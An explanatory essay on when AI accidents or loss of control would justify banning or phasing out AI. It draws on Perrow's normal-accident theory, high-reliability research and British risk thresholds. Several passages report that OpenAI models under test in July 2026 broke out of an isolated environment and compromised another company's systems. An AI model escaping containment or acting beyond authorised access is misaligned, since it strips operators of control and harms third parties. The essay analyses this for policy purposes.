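# When Accidents or Loss of Control Would Justify Banning or Phasing Out AI

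## What does it mean to ban or phase out AI because of accidents?

Banning a technology because of accidents means prohibiting it for harm that nobody meant to cause. Regulators do this with ordinary products, such as heaters that catch fire or children's car seats with weak buckles. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that works out from its inputs how to produce text, predictions, decisions or actions. It is harder to regulate this way because thousands of products can use a single AI model, and its makers often cannot explain a failure. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described such systems as powerful in many ways and fragile in others.

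Banning or phasing out AI because of accidents became a practical question in 2026. In July, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised another company's systems. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited this incident, among others, in support of a US bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a similar effort in the UK. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to order developers of general-purpose models to take corrective measures, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

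### Accidents, escalation and control

An AI accident is harm that nobody who built or ran the system intended. Arnold and Toner likewise distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse, and they sort AI accidents by what went wrong. In a robustness failure, the system performs badly on unfamiliar input. Their hypothetical example is a skin-cancer app, trained mainly on data from northern Europe, that misses cancers on dark skin. In a specification failure, the system's target leaves out something important, as when navigation apps send drivers down roads that are empty because of a wildfire. In an assurance failure, operators cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Better data or a better target may fix the first two kinds of failure in a given product, but assurance failures bear more directly on whether anyone should run the system at all.

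How many accidents AI has had depends a good deal on what people count as an accident. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions for the EU's AI Act, defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes alleged harms and near misses. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed expert meeting in December 2025, describes an unsettled dispute between people who want to count only proven damage and people who also want to count warnings. Near misses are not accidents, but they may be good evidence that an accident is coming.

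Accidental escalation happens when a small failure or dispute grows into large harm without anyone deciding that it should. For example, one driver brakes sharply in fog and thirty cars pile up. Arnold and Toner imagine an engineer who, while debugging, puts simulated figures into a public data feed for a few seconds. The figures show a surplus of electricity, so a utility's software shuts down several power plants and the region loses power. In another of their scenarios, missile-defence software mistakes glare on the horizon for a launch and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. These fictional scenarios illustrate how even a trivial fault can escalate if the systems around it are fast and connected.

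Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. The everyday case is a car on ice: the driver turns the wheel and the car keeps going straight. A skid may last two seconds and hurt nobody, and it still counts. Other writers set the bar much higher. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, surveyed the definitions in use and found that some require there to be no clear path to regaining control, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not imply that the loss is irreversible. They propose three grades:

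- *deviation*, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain;
- *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain;
- *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as harm can be, such as human extinction.

So two people can agree that "loss of control has happened" and mean events at opposite ends of that scale. If an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself) spends an afternoon on a network it had no permission to enter, the incident is at the bottom of the scale, or perhaps in the middle if the agent does real damage there.

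A technology is unmanageable if its serious failures persist despite competent and sustained efforts to prevent, detect or stop them. A dog is unmanageable in this sense if it has had three good trainers, a muzzle and a higher fence, and still gets out and bites people. If nobody ever trained the dog, its biting may only show that its owner was careless. Similarly, a careless AI test set-up can produce an alarming event that a competent one would have prevented, so the event alone does not show that the AI is unmanageable.

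Loss of control is an event, while unmanageability is a condition that becomes apparent over time, and one does not establish the other. A single loss of control may have a simple cause that engineers fix the same week. Operators might also be able to switch off every copy of a system and still find it unmanageable, because serious errors keep occurring and nobody notices until the damage is done. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) draws a similar distinction within the Chinese word for loss of control, which can mean that a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

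Imperfect safeguards also don't by themselves show that AI is unmanageable. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, concluded that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, but the same is true of methods for preventing plane crashes.

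### What a ban covers and how long it lasts

"Banning AI" can mean at least four things. The narrowest is a ban on one model. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model. A ban can also cover one use, regardless of the model. For example, the EU prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), though that rule addresses a different kind of harm from accidents. A third kind of ban covers a tier of capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, targets superintelligence, which roughly means AI that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work. The broadest ban would cover AI as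 a whole. Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but a ban on everything the AI Act defines as an AI system would reach much further and include even a spam filter that learned from examples.

The forms differ mainly in how long they last and what they do about copies already in use. A suspension is a short stop while somebody investigates or repairs, and a developer can impose one on itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026. A withdrawal ends the supply or use of a product already on the market. A recall also retrieves or disables what customers already have. The AI Act defines withdrawal slightly more narrowly, as keeping a system in the supply chain from being made available. Withdrawal and recall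 are nearly the same for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since switching off the service cuts off every customer at once. A model whose files anyone can download can be withdrawn but probably not fully recalled.

A moratorium is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A phase-out reduces use to zero on a schedule, often with exemptions while people find substitutes. A permanent ban has no planned end. All three need a trigger, which is the evidence or event that allows or obliges an authority to act. Temporary measures also need a return condition, which is what someone must show before the technology is allowed again.

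Object and form together determine what the evidence has to establish. As the object widens, it becomes necessary to show that many systems share a fault, and as the form lengthens, that nobody is likely to repair it. A few of the possible pairings:

| Object and form | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| One model, suspension | A serious failure occurred and nobody yet knows why |
| One model, recall | Copies in use will go on doing more harm than their sudden loss would do |
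| One use, permanent ban | The harm comes with the use itself, whichever model does the work |
| A tier of capability, moratorium | Nobody can at present show that models of this tier are safe, though developers may learn how |
| A tier of capability, permanent ban | No foreseeable method would make these models safe enough, or their worst accident is one that nobody could undo |
| AI as a whole, phase-out | Accidents across all uses outweigh benefits across all uses, and people can manage with substitutes |

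Evidence that justifies one kind of restriction may be almost no reason for another. One company's agent escaping its test environment is a strong reason to suspend that agent. If agents from several competent companies do the same after repeated repairs, the case for a moratorium on their whole tier starts to look serious. Neither finding would be much reason to ban spam filters.

### Two arguments for a ban

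Some people would ban AI, or some part of it, because they think nobody can manage it. They need not believe that the machines would be hostile. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), occasional malfunctions might still occur because they are difficult to rule out in advance. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have a related worry about very capable systems. In an essay quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding. They concluded that there should be limits on how far superintelligence outstrips people, which is well short of a ban on AI.

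Both are arguments about what could happen, not records of failed repairs. The International AI Safety Report, as Computer Weekly summarises it, judged that systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might become able to. The incidents of July 2026 came after that judgement but do not simply refute it, because it concerned systems operating outside *anyone's* control, a stricter standard than an operator's failure to stop something promptly.

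The other argument is about cost. It grants that operators can prevent or stop many accidents and holds that the remaining ones still do more harm than the technology does good. EU law defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the simplest version of the sum uses exactly those. Let *b* be the average benefit of one use, *p* the chance that one use leads to an accident, and *s* the average cost of an accident. The technology does more harm than good when

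*p* × *s* > *b*.

Estimating *p* requires both the number of accidents and the exposure, which is the amount of use (miles, runs, hours) in which they happened. Ten accidents in a thousand uses give a much higher estimate than ten in a billion.

Either argument can hold without the other. Suppose a city's ambulance dispatch software saves thirty lives a year by getting crews to patients faster, but twice a year it sends a crew to the wrong district and someone dies. Three capable outside teams have failed to find the cause, predict the errors or catch them in time. The software is unmanageable in the sense defined above, but on the record so far it saves far more people than it kills. Now suppose a supermarket runs delivery robots on the pavement. Its engineers know why the robots hit people, and a lower speed limit has cut collisions from forty a year to four. An attendant beside each robot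 would prevent the rest, but the attendant's wage would be more than the robot saves. The four collisions cost €200,000 a year in injuries and the robots save €50,000, so the robots are not worth having even though they are under control.

The ambulance case is more uncomfortable, I think for most readers as well as for regulators, because the judgment depends so heavily on "the record so far." If nobody knows why the errors happen, nobody can be confident that next year will bring two of them rather than two hundred. Someone who wants the software gone can say that its net benefit can't be reliably estimated until there is a limit on how much harm the errors could do. Someone who wants to keep it can answer that removing it would mean a known and certain loss of thirty people a year. A few more years of use would supply the numbers they disagree about, but when a technology's worst accident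 might be irreversible, the dispute is over whether to wait for those numbers.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who must produce convincing evidence, and therefore who loses when the evidence is weak. A poorly understood model stays on the market if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but stays off if the developer must show that it is safe. Evidence about AI is often weak, so the burden of proof can decide the outcome before anyone has examined an accident.

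The AI Act leaves much of the burden of proof with the regulator. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for mitigation measures when its evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which means large-scale risk from the most capable models. It can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall under a vaguer condition, "where necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the regulator gather evidence by appointing independent experts and requesting access to the model, including source code. The Sanders–Casar bill would reverse that burden for advanced systems by requiring federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

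Some proposals stop short of a general ban. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with a regulator able to block a model that proves too dangerous. Someone would still have to find the danger before the regulator could act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has suggested that a company's own warning could be enough. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she acknowledged that such warnings might be marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

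The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is strongest where an accident would be irreversible, because the regulator might not have proof of danger until the accident happens. Miotti (2026) takes this position in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. At the meeting that The Future Society summarised, opponents of precaution objected that such requirements can be burdensome, speculative and hard to sustain politically. No finite amount of testing can prove that a system will never fail, so a duty to prove safety with no stated standard amounts to a permanent ban. A workable rule has to specify how safe a system must be, in which uses and on what evidence.

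The burden of proof can also shift from the regulator to the developer. A regulator may have to show that a model is dangerous in order to withdraw it, and the developer may then have to show that the repair worked before the model can return. In private lawsuits, a victim in most countries must prove that a particular company was negligent. The Future Society considers this close to impossible when the harm resulted from decisions by several companies, none of which was careless on its own. It suggests strict liability for serious accidents, which means the victim need not prove fault.

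## When should a dangerous technology be given up rather than repaired?

A duty to show that a repair worked makes sense only if repair is possible. It usually is. Investigators find the faulty part, the maker replaces it, and the product goes back into use. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that the worst accidents in some technologies come from the way their parts affect each other, so replacing a part does little to prevent them. He thought societies should give up a few of these technologies and keep the rest, based on how much harm an accident could do and how hard each technology would be to replace.

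### Why Perrow thought some accidents were unavoidable

Perrow separated component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, something breaks and the consequences follow in an order the designers anticipated, as when a tyre bursts and the car swerves. In a system accident, several failures, often small, interact in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow also called these "normal accidents" because they result from the structure of the system, however rare they are. *Book Review Normal Accidents* (Piccard, 2011) gives Perrow's estimates for US nuclear plants. About 10% of the roughly 3,000 events that plants reported each year were accidents, and perhaps 5% to 10% of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

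A technology is prone to system accidents if it combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures in different places can combine in ways that operators do not expect and cannot quickly understand. For example, if one device cools part of a plant and heats another, its failure upsets both, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts. A plant with 1,000 valves has 499,500 possible pairs of wrongly set valves and about 166 million sets of three, which is too many for anyone to write a procedure for each.

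Tight coupling means trouble in one part of a system quickly reaches the others, with little slack to absorb it. A chemical reaction, for example, continues while engineers decide how to respond. A post office is loosely coupled because letters can pile up in bags until somebody fixes a broken sorting machine.

Complexity and tight coupling are each tolerable alone. People at a university, which is complex, have weeks to sort out the odd effects of a timetable change. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how it can fail and can plan for it. When a system with both properties goes wrong, its operators don't understand the problem and have no time to work it out. Because no part is perfect, several will eventually fail together in a way nobody planned for. Perrow plotted technologies on an accident grid, with interactions running from linear (simple and expected) to complex on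 one axis and coupling from loose to tight on the other. He placed nuclear plants near the complex, tightly coupled corner.

He also thought that no organisation could run such a system well. Operators must be free to improvise, because the system is complex enough to produce situations the rulebook does not cover. But the system also needs central control, because its parts are so tightly coupled that an improvised action in one place disrupts the others.

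### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor heated water in a sealed primary loop, which passed its heat to a secondary loop, whose steam drove the turbine. Piccard describes four failures:

1. About a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purified the secondary loop. The leak probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps, so the loop no longer carried heat away.
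2. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed the valves on their pipes two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights, and operators took eight minutes to discover the problem.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel goes on producing heat for days. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let coolant out. It then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The light really showed only that the signal to close had gone out. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the coolant escaped.

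All four came within the first thirteen seconds. The operators then, understandably, made things worse. According to Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), no instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The operators could see that a connected tank was filling up, which can seriously damage a plant, so they cut back the emergency water supply. That left the core short of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Thirty-three hours into the accident, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building and produced about half the pressure the building could withstand.

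A presidential commission put most of the blame for the Three Mile Island accident on the operators. Perrow replied that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same choice in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer then wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. Some colleagues feared that the new advice would cause the other kind of damage, and the memo went out only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after the first draft. Within months, the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts largely reversed them.

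Relief valves like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. That is an unusually long list of warnings, and it can make the accident look preventable. Perrow answered that utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that only hindsight shows which ones mattered. This is a good reply to anyone who blames one careless manager, but it is weaker as proof that nobody could have prevented the accident, because a light showing the valve's actual position would have told the operators what was wrong.

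Each safeguard added to repair a dangerous technology is another part that can fail. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, part of the core melted after a piece of metal sheeting, which safety advisers had insisted on, tore loose and blocked the coolant. Safeguards can also encourage people to take more risks. According to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow found that new safety equipment on ships mostly led owners to demand faster work. He accepted that safeguards prevent many accidents but denied that they could prevent all of them.

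### Which technologies Perrow would give up

A technology that is bound to have accidents may still be worth keeping. Perrow therefore drew a policy grid, with net catastrophic potential on one axis and the cost of alternatives on the other, and divided it into three regions.

| Verdict | Position on the policy grid | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
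| Restrict | Somewhat less dangerous, or harder to replace | Recombinant DNA research, some marine transport |
| Tolerate and improve | Low catastrophic potential, or very costly alternatives | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road traffic |

Perrow judged a technology's catastrophic potential by who would be hurt as well as how many. He left out operators and gave special weight to bystanders and future generations, who had not chosen the risk. By that measure, nuclear weapons, nuclear power and recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) were the most dangerous technologies on his list. He would have abandoned nuclear power because he thought solar power and safe coal plants could replace it, though he conceded the economic disruption would be "serious". He saw no technological necessity for nuclear weapons either. He put DNA research in a middle group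 of technologies that people could hardly do without or whose benefits justified some risk.

Perrow admitted that these placements were "impressionistic", and his placement of chemical plants under "tolerate and improve" looked doubtful within months. He expected accidents at these plants to kill hundreds of bystanders, not thousands. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed about 2,000 people immediately and perhaps 8,000 later. The placement might still be right, but only if replacing chemical plants would be very expensive.

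The 1985 review also criticised Perrow for saying little about ordinary pollution, which he did not count as an accident. The omission matters for his verdict on nuclear power, since coal does much of its harm in normal operation. Any country that closes its reactors, as Germany later did, has to count the harm from whatever replaces them.

### Can good organisation or redesign prevent system accidents?

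Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous operations with very few accidents. On US aircraft carriers, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The researchers credited the low accident rates to such practices, along with expertise, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes. These organisations get around Perrow's dilemma about control by having leaders set common goals and a strong safety culture from the centre, while the people on the spot make the urgent decisions. If the researchers are right, a bad accident record may be a reason to replace the operator rather than give up the technology.

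Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), doubted that these lessons apply well to other organisations. The researchers who drew the lessons had picked organisations with good safety records, which does not show that the organisations' practices caused those records. The organisations also had stable technology that they understood almost completely, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather. AI developers replace their models several times a year and often cannot explain what a model did, so they lack the conditions under which those practices seem to have worked.

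The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons. If discipline, money and fear of disaster can make an organisation reliable, they should do so there. Sagan examined cases including the Cuban missile crisis and the 1968 crash of a US bomber near Thule, Greenland, and found previously unknown near-accidents in declassified archives. In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of his research, he gave three reasons why safety efforts fell short. Backup devices often introduced hidden faults that could disable several safeguards at once, failures spread quickly through tightly coupled systems, and people with narrow interests learned too little from mistakes. In *The limits of safety* (1993), he concluded that a serious accident would eventually happen unless the US radically changed its nuclear posture.

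But no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues remark that the near-accidents Sagan describes could show either how lucky the US was or how well its defences worked. His evidence counts strongly against the view that good organisation removes the danger, but it does not establish that a catastrophe is inevitable.

Leveson and colleagues' main objection to Perrow is that he never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to test his theory. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred them partly from how often each technology had system accidents, which would make the argument circular. The critics add that aircraft have very few accidents even though Perrow's grid places them among the complex, tightly coupled systems, while mining, which he rated lower on both measures, has always been dangerous. This comparison is less damaging than it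 looks because the grid concerns system accidents, and many mining deaths have simpler causes, such as a roof collapse. But Perrow's claim that system accidents are inevitable is also hard to refute, because it doesn't say how soon they will happen. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues that inevitability hardly matters in practice if the expected wait for an accident is longer than the system's working life.

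The more practical objection is that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a system will be. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept planes far apart, which leaves time to correct a controller's mistake before anyone is hurt. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material or remove an unnecessary connection, which may make a system simpler as well as safer. Perrow thought better reactors were possible, but no reactor design can stop used fuel from producing heat after shutdown. The choice between repairing a technology and giving it up therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from a design that engineers could change or from the process itself.

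### Nuclear power after 1984

Perrow expected worse accidents than Three Mile Island. In 1981 he predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near-accidents at US plants within five years. This forecast is hard to check because he did not define a near-accident. In 1985 the US nuclear regulator estimated at least a 50% chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005.

The US had no other accident as severe as Three Mile Island by 2005. The industry had accumulated about 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) by the time of that accident. If accidents that severe had continued at a rate of one per 500 reactor-years, the seventy or so US plants then in existence would have had three or four more by 2005. The US record favours those who thought repair could work, although a rate based on a single accident is a poor guide.

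Elsewhere the record was worse, with Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Perrow had written in 1981 that an earthquake or storm could easily knock out a plant's main and backup systems together, and at Fukushima an earthquake and tsunami did roughly that. Fukushima is therefore good evidence for his claim that nuclear power has catastrophic potential, but weaker evidence for his theory of system accidents, which are supposed to be accidents nobody foresees. *Nuclear accidents* (2018), an essay on the history of reactors and weapons, found that many accidents killed very few people but called their frequency alarming. Perrow was right that serious accidents would continue, but whether they justified abandoning nuclear power depends on what would have replaced it.

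### Normal accidents in AI

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI applications may be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power, because the models are opaque and often act faster than a person can intervene. Near misses may also go unrecognised, because nobody knows what one looks like inside such a system. Maas thought the danger was greatest where rivals compete on speed, and he warned of a "flash war" in which opposing military systems trigger each other. He considered AI less dangerous where its output passes through a slow human institution before any action is taken, as when a judge reads a risk score before passing sentence. AI is easier to reconfigure than a power plant, so Maas proposed looser connections, more transparent models and a greater variety of systems, though he called these ideas largely speculative.

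Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a scoring scheme for particular AI systems. An assessor rates coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, and estimates how long an output takes to have an effect, how well people can observe the system, how much attention they pay to it and how easily they could correct a failure. The worst possible damage is harder to estimate. For an AI that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, the worst case is a lost day's work if the backup cooling holds, a ruined core if it fails, or harm to millions if the containment fails too. The paper's view of AI is out of date. Five years before the OpenAI breakout of July 2026, they reported that people did not believe AI systems could escape the simulations used to test them.

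Recent work applies these ideas to groups of AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's error becomes another agent's input and can spread without anyone noticing. It cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports a classification of failures based on 1,642 records of agents working together. The failures include faulty specifications, misunderstandings between agents and poor checking of results. The paper concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

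AI agents may also be less independent of one another than they look. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that a weakness in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it. If an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it share a model, the reviewer may miss exactly the mistakes the writer makes. Adding a second reviewer that uses the same model would help less than we would expect if their errors were independent, much as Sagan found with backup devices.

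Other papers look at the people in charge. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that unsafe practices in AI development have come to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet, a pattern researchers identified after the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many developers confuse making AI work better with making it safer, which requires a design that eliminates hazards or recovers from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's work to a particular AI deployment has to explain which interactions would cause the accident, rather than just calling AI "complex".

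### Three AI systems on Perrow's grids

Perrow's grids can't give one verdict for AI as a whole, because the answer depends on what a system is connected to. Here is one way to place three different systems:

| System | Accident grid | Policy grid | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers questions | Complex, loose | Tolerate and improve | Many people act on the same error |
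| A large fleet of agents that write and release code | Complex, usually tight | Restrict | The code is harmless, or releases are slow and reversible |
| AI that decides on nuclear launches | Complex, tight | Abandon | AI would prevent more false alarms than it causes |

A chatbot is opaque, but it is loosely coupled because its user can doubt an answer and check it elsewhere. That classification is less certain if millions of people use the same model. Suppose an update makes a popular chatbot give the wrong dose for a common children's medicine, and several hundred parents follow its advice before anyone notices. More people could die than in a plane crash, even without a chain of interacting failures. Perrow was mainly concerned with disasters that kill many people at once, so his grid can understate the danger of small harms that add up.

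Suppose a bank has 5,000 coding agents writing, reviewing and releasing changes to its payment software. If changes go live within minutes, an error can spread through thousands of accounts before any employee understands it. The bank could instead hold each change for a day, release it to 1% of customers first and keep the old version ready, which would make the agents much less tightly coupled to the payments. Leveson and colleagues' point about redesign suggests that the bank should restrict its agents in this way before it considers giving them up. The verdict also depends on what the code does. If the agents only changed the colours on the bank's website, "tolerate and improve" would be enough.

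The bank's alternatives may become less practical over time. Today it might be able to go back to human programmers, though the work would be slower. In five years those programmers may have left, and perhaps nobody will understand the code. A technology can move out of Perrow's "abandon" region because people have come to depend on it, even if it has become no safer.

The case for a ban is strongest for AI that would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Officers may have only minutes to judge a warning, an error could kill millions, and people can keep making these decisions themselves, as they have for decades. The case is weaker for AI that sorts maintenance records for the same forces, because there is time to correct its mistakes.

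Supporters of using AI in launch decisions could point to the near-accidents Sagan describes and argue that tired, frightened officers are dangerous too. The comparison is fair, because Perrow considers a technology's *net* catastrophic potential. But supporters would have to show that the AI does better in a real crisis, and there are too few records of real crises to test this. A better proposal might be an AI that can only advise officers to doubt a warning. Even that would carry some risk, because officers might come to treat the absence of such advice as confirmation that an attack was real.

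## How much harm outweighs the benefits?

Perrow placed technologies on his policy grid by judgement. A regulator who wants to ban something usually has to say more explicitly how much harm is too much. Regulators can use several rules to decide this, and these can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### The break-even chance of a catastrophe

The simplest rule is to compare expected values, as in the earlier test of whether *p* × *s* exceeds *b*, this time counting lives per year. Suppose a technology saves 10,000 lives a year but could have an accident that kills 10 million people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved when

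*p* × 10,000,000 = 10,000,

so the break-even chance *p* is 0.001, or 0.1% a year. If the accident would kill all 8 billion people alive, the same sum gives 10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1.25 in a million a year. When the chance is higher than that, a ban saves lives on average.

The 10,000 must include only people who would die because of a ban. If doctors could save 9,000 of the 10,000 with older methods, the technology saves only 1,000 more, and the break-even chance for the smaller accident falls to 0.01%. This calculation applies Perrow's point about the cost of alternatives.

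Regulators don't always need to know the exact chance of an accident. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* suggests break-even analysis for cases where experts can give only a range. If they put the yearly chance of the 10-million-death accident between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, the technology's benefits outweigh the expected harm across the whole range. If the range is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the analysis can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

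Even if the probability were known, many people would reject the break-even answer. At a 0.1% yearly chance, there is about a 95% chance that fifty years pass without the accident and the technology saves half a million people, and about a 5% chance that the accident happens and kills 10 million. A risk-averse person gives the accident extra weight and wants its probability well below break-even. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes risk aversion from ambiguity aversion, which means assuming unfavourable odds because the precise odds are unknown.

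The calculation also leaves out the people who would never be born if an accident killed everyone. If 80 billion people would otherwise be born over the next several centuries, counting them lowers the break-even chance of extinction from 1.25 in a million to about 0.11 in a million. Others would leave them out because they think someone who never exists loses nothing.

The result of this calculation also doesn't depend on who bears the risk. It is the same whether the 10 million potential victims use the technology themselves or live in another country and get nothing from it.

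### Tolerable and intolerable risk

British safety regulation limits how much danger anyone may impose on people, however much others benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, first set out its approach in 1988 for nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies it to hazards in general and sorts risks into three regions.

Risks in the *unacceptable* region are ruled out whatever their benefits, unless the operator can reduce them or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the *tolerable* region, people put up with a risk for its benefits, but the operator must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. The operator can refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so a safeguard that costs somewhat more than that per life saved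 can't be refused on cost alone. Risks in the *broadly acceptable* region are so small that HSE usually asks for nothing further.

HSE gives these guidelines for one person's chance of dying in a year:

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Risktec, a safety consultancy, reports that hazardous industries in other countries generally use the same figures. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, British construction workers faced a risk of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

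An individual limit doesn't distinguish between fifty separate deaths and one accident that kills fifty people. For large accidents, HSE therefore uses a frequency-fatality curve, or FN curve. It plots a number of deaths, *N*, on the horizontal axis and how often accidents kill *N* or more people on the vertical axis. HSE's limit is one point on this graph. HSE considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year.

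Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a fire that kills 60 people and a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a gas leak that kills 200. Both accidents count towards the curve at 50 deaths, so its value there is the sum of the two chances, about 1 in 6,700, which is within the limit. If the fire became twice as likely, the total would be 1 in 4,000 and the plant would exceed the limit, even though neither accident would exceed it alone.

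Limits on individual risk work badly for global catastrophes. A 0.1% yearly chance of 10 million deaths, spread evenly over the world's population, gives each person a 1 in 800,000 yearly chance of dying, which is almost "broadly acceptable". If all the potential victims live in one country of 60 million, each person's risk is 1 in 6,000, which is unacceptable. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would just meet the limit for the public, although it adds up to about a 1% chance per century.

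HSE's limit for large accidents is much stricter. If we extend it by requiring that an accident with ten times as many deaths be ten times rarer, an accident that kills 10 million people would have to happen less than once in a billion years. That is a million times rarer than the expected-value rule requires. HSE did not intend its limit to be used this way. It based the figure on the risk that ministers had accepted from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warned that the limit might not suit even burst dams or crowd crushes. But anyone who proposes a limit for AI has to choose between one like HSE's and the expected-value rule, or justify one in between.

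HSE considers a ban in two rare situations. The first is when the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody can be confident any safeguard would work in practice. The second is when experts think the safeguards are adequate but the public, acting through democratic processes, still rejects the risk. In 1967 Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from a solid into a vapour, because it was very difficult to keep workers from being exposed. HSE's reasoning in that case is close to the first situation. HSE also considers what a ban would lead to, since banning one solvent may push firms towards a more dangerous one.

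### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

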